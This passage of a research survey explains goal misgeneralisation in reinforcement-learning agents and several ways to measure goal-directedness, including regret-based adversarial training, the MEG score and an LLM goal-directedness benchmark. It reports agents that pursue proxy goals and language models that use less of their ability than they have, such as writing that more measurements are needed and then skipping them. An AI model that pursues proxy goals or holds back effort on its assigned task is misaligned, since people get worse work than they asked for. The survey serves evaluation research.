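Minimising worst-case regret closes this gap in theory. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level and on every mixture of levels in deployment. With ε = 0.01, the 0.76 loss can't occur. The developer doesn't need to know what the proxy is, because an adversary searching for high regret will find levels where the cheese is away from the corner and the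 mouse ignores it. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the bound rises from ε to ε + η.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a converse: a policy within ε of the best average under every possible mixture of levels must also be within ε of the smallest worst-case regret. So any training method that protects against all changes of environment must produce a policy that meets this criterion.

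It matters that the adversary selects mazes for high regret rather than low scores. In some mazes the cheese is walled in, so every policy scores zero. An adversary that minimises the score can keep choosing these mazes, and the mouse learns nothing from them. An adversary that maximises regret avoids them, because their regret is zero when no policy could have scored higher. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training with an adversary that minimised the score didn't produce a policy that performed capably on any levels.

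### Mice in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid to test whether the theorems' conclusions hold for real training methods.

- In the first, the mouse should reach the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ends the episode. The input to the network shows the dish six times over, to make it a tempting thing to learn.
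- In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish between the goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no such levels and on only such levels. Each trained agent then played 256 mazes that distinguish between the goals.

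The ordinary method, *domain randomisation*, draws training mazes at random with the given share of distinguishing mazes. The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 mazes on which the current agent seems to have the highest regret, and train on those. One, PLR, can only replay mazes it has already drawn. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies by moving walls, the mouse and, in the third game, single keys or chests. In the main experiments, these alterations couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one.

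With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy in the corner game and the key game until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible result in each maze, which worked well in all three games even when only one training maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

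The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well on ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The regret-based methods did better because they changed which mazes the agents trained on. In most cases, their stores held far more distinguishing mazes than random sampling would have supplied.

The protection was uneven. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent per setting on 122 copies of a corner-game maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Even some of the better agents failed to collect the cheese when it was on certain squares. An average over random test mazes could easily miss these failures. Someone assessing a finished system could instead search for the levels with the highest regret, as the adversary does.

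### Where the remedy falls short

The regret-based methods also failed when no training maze was distinguishing and the alterations couldn't create one, because the adversary then had no way to reach such a maze. When ACCEL could move the cheese anywhere, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, it succeeded even with no distinguishing mazes in the original training set. The developer therefore doesn't need to guess the proxy, but does have to provide a range of possible levels wide enough to expose it.

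The adversary must also estimate regret, which requires estimating the best possible result. The exact method calculates this result for each maze, which in the key game already requires checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. Nobody can do this outside such small games, so the practical method uses the best result the agent has achieved on the level.

This substitute worked badly in the key game. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 2.8, the agent usually gets 1.5, and its best attempt so far got 1.6. The true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary discards a maze that the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. They attributed this to the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing mazes, which made the agent unlikely ever to get a high return by luck. An assessor who measures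 regret against the best known performance has the same problem, since a system that has always pursued the wrong goal will seem to have little room for improvement.

Hidden information weakens the theorem. Suppose the list of levels contains the locked lever game, where the player can't see which lever pays, and an easy game where a label shows it. No player can get its worst-case regret in the locked game below 5 coins. A player who wastes five of its ten pulls in the easy game also has a regret of 5 there, which doesn't raise its worst case, so minimising worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer a player who wastes none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee that allows for this, and point to a refinement in which training goes on to reduce regret in the other levels once it can't reduce the worst-case regret any further.

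The regret-based methods also need more computing time. A run in the corner or dish game took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that the approach will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should also make an adversary that is better at finding or inventing the rare situations that matter. That would help with the search, and perhaps with estimating the best possible result, but they would still be assuming that the reward is correct in those situations. When Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape, the training reward did not determine which feature the agent was meant to pursue. An adversary could have produced that maze, but nobody could have measured the regret of either choice without first deciding which object the agent was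 meant to collect.

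## Measures of goal-directedness that can be computed

The description complexities in Kosoy's unbounded score cannot be computed, so judging an actual system requires a different measure. Some researchers make "there is some goal" computable by replacing it with a weighted sum over a list of goals, or with a maximum over a class of them. Others write one goal into the system's instructions instead of searching for one. These choices affect what a good score implies about untested environments.

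### Goals against mechanical explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not a device. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal combined with a planner that picks the best action for it, apart from occasional errors. Each candidate explanation gives some probability to the actions that the system took. The method averages these probabilities over all goals to get M_g, and over all devices to get M_d. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

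P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d), where M_g = Σ_u w_u · π_u(actions)

Here w_u is the prior weight of goal u, and π_u(actions) is the probability that a planner with that goal would take the observed actions, averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1.

In the lever game, for example, suppose a label shows before each pull which lever will pay, each lever pays on ten of twenty pulls, and a player always follows the label. A planner that wants coins and has error rate ε would do this with probability (1 − ε)²⁰, which averages 1/21 over ε. A device that reacts to the label has two unknown probabilities, one for each label, and matches the player with an average probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The planner model fits better because it uses a single error rate for both labels, so the player is an agent with probability 121/142, or 85%.

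| Player | Candidate goals | Devices considered | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | Coins | React to the label | 85% |
| Stay-left | Coins | React to the label | 0.003% |
| Stay-left | Coins, left pulls | React to the label | 74% |
| Stay-left | Coins, left pulls | Ignore the label | 33% |

Stay-left always pulls left, so its behaviour is the same in all three rows. The assessor first concludes that it is almost certainly a device, then that it is probably an agent once she adds "left pulls" to the list of goals, and then that it is probably a device after all once she considers simpler devices.

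Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted to the cell in front of them and their own last move, which allows about 280 trillion different rules even without randomness.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also clearly favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. Running in circles and turning at walls were both classified as device behaviour. Neither kind of explanation fitted 100 random moves well, but the probability of a device was 92%.

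In the most revealing case, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. The odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device if an agent must keep one goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if it may occasionally change goals.

The sum doesn't select a goal, but Bayes' rule also gives each goal a probability, which an assessor can use in a new environment. If the triangle wants the magenta balloon and the balloon is moved, the triangle should take the new best route, which the assessor can work out. A device would keep applying its old rule, so the two explanations can lead to different predictions about a new grid. Orseau and colleagues' experiments don't test this use, because they fit explanations to completed paths and don't carry a goal over to another grid.

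With longer lists, the method has the same problem as Kosoy's unbounded score. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. One such device is a program that contains a planner and a goal, so describing a system as a device rather than an agent adds at most the length of the planner. Counting computing time weakens this limit. But if the agents' planning time is not counted, almost everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the length of the goal twice.

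### How well a goal predicts the actions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses random behaviour as its baseline instead of devices. Its score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

To avoid assuming that the system is good at pursuing its goal, MEG uses a family of model policies. Each one reaches a certain expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the model policy π_β picks action a with probability proportional to e^(β·U(a)). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For a system that can see the state of its environment and has |A| actions to choose from at each step,

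MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the state, and the logarithms are natural. In practice, a program starts with some β and compares the utility of the model policy with that of the real system. If the system earns more, the program raises β, and if it earns less, the program lowers it.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

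A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MEG is therefore no substitute for regret, since a system can have the highest possible MEG for a goal and also the highest possible regret. The researchers mention a version that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. (Orseau and colleagues' formula has the same symmetry when there are only two actions, because it allows error rates up to 100%.)

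When nobody knows the goal, the measure takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. This is another "there exists" claim, and the function that gives the maximum is its witness. Kosoy excludes contrived goals by penalising complexity, whereas MEG limits what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, the researchers warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the utility function may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three candidates: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

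They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and wind that blows the agent towards it 30% of the time. The agent earns 10 points per step at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. In one experiment they extended the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each region. For the last column, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

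| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The researchers say the middle column drops because an easier goal leaves more ways to do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The drop isn't steady, since the figure for four squares is slightly higher than the figure for three. The last column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's moves better than the reward for which the policy is optimal.

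The witness found in this way is narrower than the goal that produced the behaviour, which matters for generalisation. If someone walled off the nearest squares, the agent would have no reason to visit the others under the narrow goal, but would go to them under the actual reward. An assessor who based her prediction on the narrow goal could not tell from the original grid that it was wrong.

The first row shows a problem with the search. A maximum over a class that contains the actual reward can't be lower than 37.8, so if the network can represent that reward, the search stopped too early. The researchers do say that the method gives only a lower bound.

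The other experiment used a policy that departed from the best action with a set probability. At 10%, its MEG for the actual reward was 2.4, and the highest value found over the class was 26.1. At 50%, these values were 0.20 and 2.9. Occasional errors seem to reduce MEG for the actual reward disproportionately, perhaps because a slip near the cliff loses so much utility that the matching model policy has to be very random. A low MEG for a stated goal is therefore weak evidence that the system isn't pursuing it.

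MEG applies only to the situations in which the assessor measures it. Over ten labelled pulls in world A, stay-left has a MEG for coins of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, the maximum. If half the pulls come from world B, its MEG for coins is 0, because it then finds the paying lever no more often than chance. The researchers point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions on the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

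MEG also can't always distinguish a goal from a means to it. The paper proves that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high. For example, if a mouse can get cheese only by reaching a certain square, its MEG for reaching the square will be at least as high as its MEG for getting the cheese. An assessor has to move the cheese to find out which of the two the mouse is pursuing.

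### Language models with a goal in the prompt

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write the goal into the prompt, so their measure has no quantifier over goals. They ask how much of its ability a model uses for the task it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

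A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The researchers use simpler subtasks to estimate the result a model would get if it used its full ability. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors drawn from this test to the real block heights and builds a tower from the two blocks that look highest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model could have achieved by measuring as carefully as it did in the separate test.

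The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers while some moves went wrong and irrelevant text interrupted the work, and to do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer systems have since replaced all eight.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and carried on without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, which the experiment can't rule out for them on the tasks that involved measuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities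 allowed.

One minus GD is a kind of regret, measured as the shortfall from the best that a policy with the same abilities could do, as a share of the possible improvement over chance. Because this benchmark depends on the system, the regret need not rank systems in the same order as expected utility. Suppose random towers average 15 cm. Model A could average 17.4 cm but averages 16.8 cm, while model B could average 17.0 cm but averages 16.6 cm. A builds higher towers but has a GD of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for B. A buyer who needs tall towers should therefore choose A, even though GD would show a researcher that A holds back more.

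The same pattern appeared in the experiments. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, and this unused skill lowered their GD.

As evidence about new situations, Everitt and colleagues point out that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, when they counted measurements or checked whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. These results suggest that a model's score on one task helps predict its score on another. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks from dozens of fields. GD also doesn't detect goals outside the prompt. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and measuring each block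 only once might serve that goal well.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether pursuit of a stated goal survives a change of environment. The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and told it to walk to a goal square. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97% on 7 by 7 grids to 79% on 15 by 15 grids. They then rotated the grids, mirrored them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty, and found no statistically significant difference in performance.

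The model did worse in grids with an added object that looked like a goal. When a key opened a door on the only route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in identical grids without the key.

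Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. A test that only rotated the grids would have missed this. As with CoinRun, detecting it required an environment in which the intended goal and a rival goal led to different moves.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's wrong moves were reasonable given its internal representation of the map. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, and the probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

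That is plausible, but 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would count as correct by chance on a map with random errors. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the reconstructed maps explained more of the moves, but some of that increase is automatic because more moves then count as correct. Changing the model's internal activity in a single layer didn't change its moves, so the experiments haven't established that the model acts on the map the probe reconstructs.

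### Competence at every goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace "there is some goal" with "for all goals in a class". Their agent receives a goal as an instruction. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into sequences (reach state 1, then state 2) and alternatives (complete either of two sequences). The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

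The assumption is that for every goal ψ up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance:

P(ψ achieved by π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π′ P(ψ achieved by π′)

If δ = 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. This regret bound limits the shortfall as a proportion of the best possible result.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the policy of such an agent can work out how the environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state, and P̂ the estimate derived from the policy. For any depth n above 1,

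|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent at depth 51 and a true probability of 1/2, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the optimal success rate, the limit rises to about 0.14, and at depth 5,001 it falls to about 0.014. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it can attempt long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception, because at depth 51 the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be as large as 0.02, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

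The proof gives the agent either-or goals. With the lever, such a goal could be to press a red button and then get at most k coins from 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then get more than k. The agent has to choose a button before it pulls, and a competent agent will choose the one whose outcome is more likely. If it presses blue for every k below 70 and red from 70 onwards, an observer can infer from these choices alone that the lever pays about 70% of the time.

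The definition "there is some goal" could never provide this. Stay-left is optimal in every lever world for the goal of pulling left, yet it contains no information about which lever gives the reward. An agent competent at every goal in the class can't rely on a fixed habit, because some of the goals require the opposite behaviour. The assessor also sets the goals, so no one can pick a goal afterwards to fit the behaviour. In principle, an accurate model of the environment is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined goal in it, including untested ones.

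The assumption isn't quite as strong as it sounds, because the proof uses only n of the goals and the agent doesn't have to be competent at the rest. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the extracted model was more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals with low average regret, and its average error shrank at the same rate as in the theorem. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, it can be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is optimal.

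The guarantee covers new goals in the same environment, but not new environments. A player who has learned only that the left lever gives coins in world A could be perfect there at collecting coins, avoiding them or alternating between the two, and then fail at all three in world B. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them showing that an agent that adapts to enough changes of environment must have learned what causes what. They argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment. For example, a player may know that a bell rings whenever a lamp lights up, which is enough for every goal on that machine, without knowing whether disconnecting the lamp would silence the bell.

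The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps such as the locked lever game. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title that the result holds even when the agent cannot see the full state.

A system that meets this assumption may not have a goal of its own. It is good at pursuing whatever goal someone gives it, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show what the system would do without instructions.

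### Does the score depend on the observer?

The calculations above strongly support Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that such scores reflect the fit of a formal model and so can't be objective. Adding one goal to the list changed the classification of stay-left from device to agent, and allowing the goal to change did the same for the triangle.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker objections to MEG than they look. In one, a mouse faces a black hole instead of cheese and ends up in it whichever way it moves. They argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models its choices. But if every policy gets the same utility, the only model policy in MEG's family is the random one, which predicts the mouse no better than chance. The mouse therefore scores 0 whether or not the two routes are modelled as different choices.

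In a more serious example, two mice look for the same cheese and each decides where to go by watching the other. Each decision then depends on the other, but the causal models behind MEG don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can avoid the loop by splitting time into small steps, so that each mouse reacts to what the other has just done. The second mouse is then treated as part of the first one's environment. The resulting score applies only to a mouse with that particular companion, because a different companion counts as a new environment.

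The developers of these measures mostly accept that they depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Looking inside the system doesn't remove this dependence. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard as a reason to go beyond behaviour, but they still had to decide what to probe for and how to score the blurred maps the probe produced.

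The best reply is that the observer chooses the model but not how well it predicts. In the changing-goal case, both versions of the agent explanation had to assign a probability to each of the triangle's moves using only the earlier ones. The version that allowed the goal to change gave the whole path a probability of about e⁻³⁰, and the version that didn't gave it about e⁻⁹². The first version therefore predicted the path far better, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same numbers. Allowing changes also spreads probability over more paths, so the first version would have done slightly worse than the second if the triangle had kept to one balloon.

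This reply works only if the observer chooses the models before seeing the behaviour. The 74% for stay-left means little if the observer added "left pulls" to the list afterwards.

The objection is weaker against Richens and colleagues' assumption, because that assumption is about how often a system achieves goals that someone has specified in advance.
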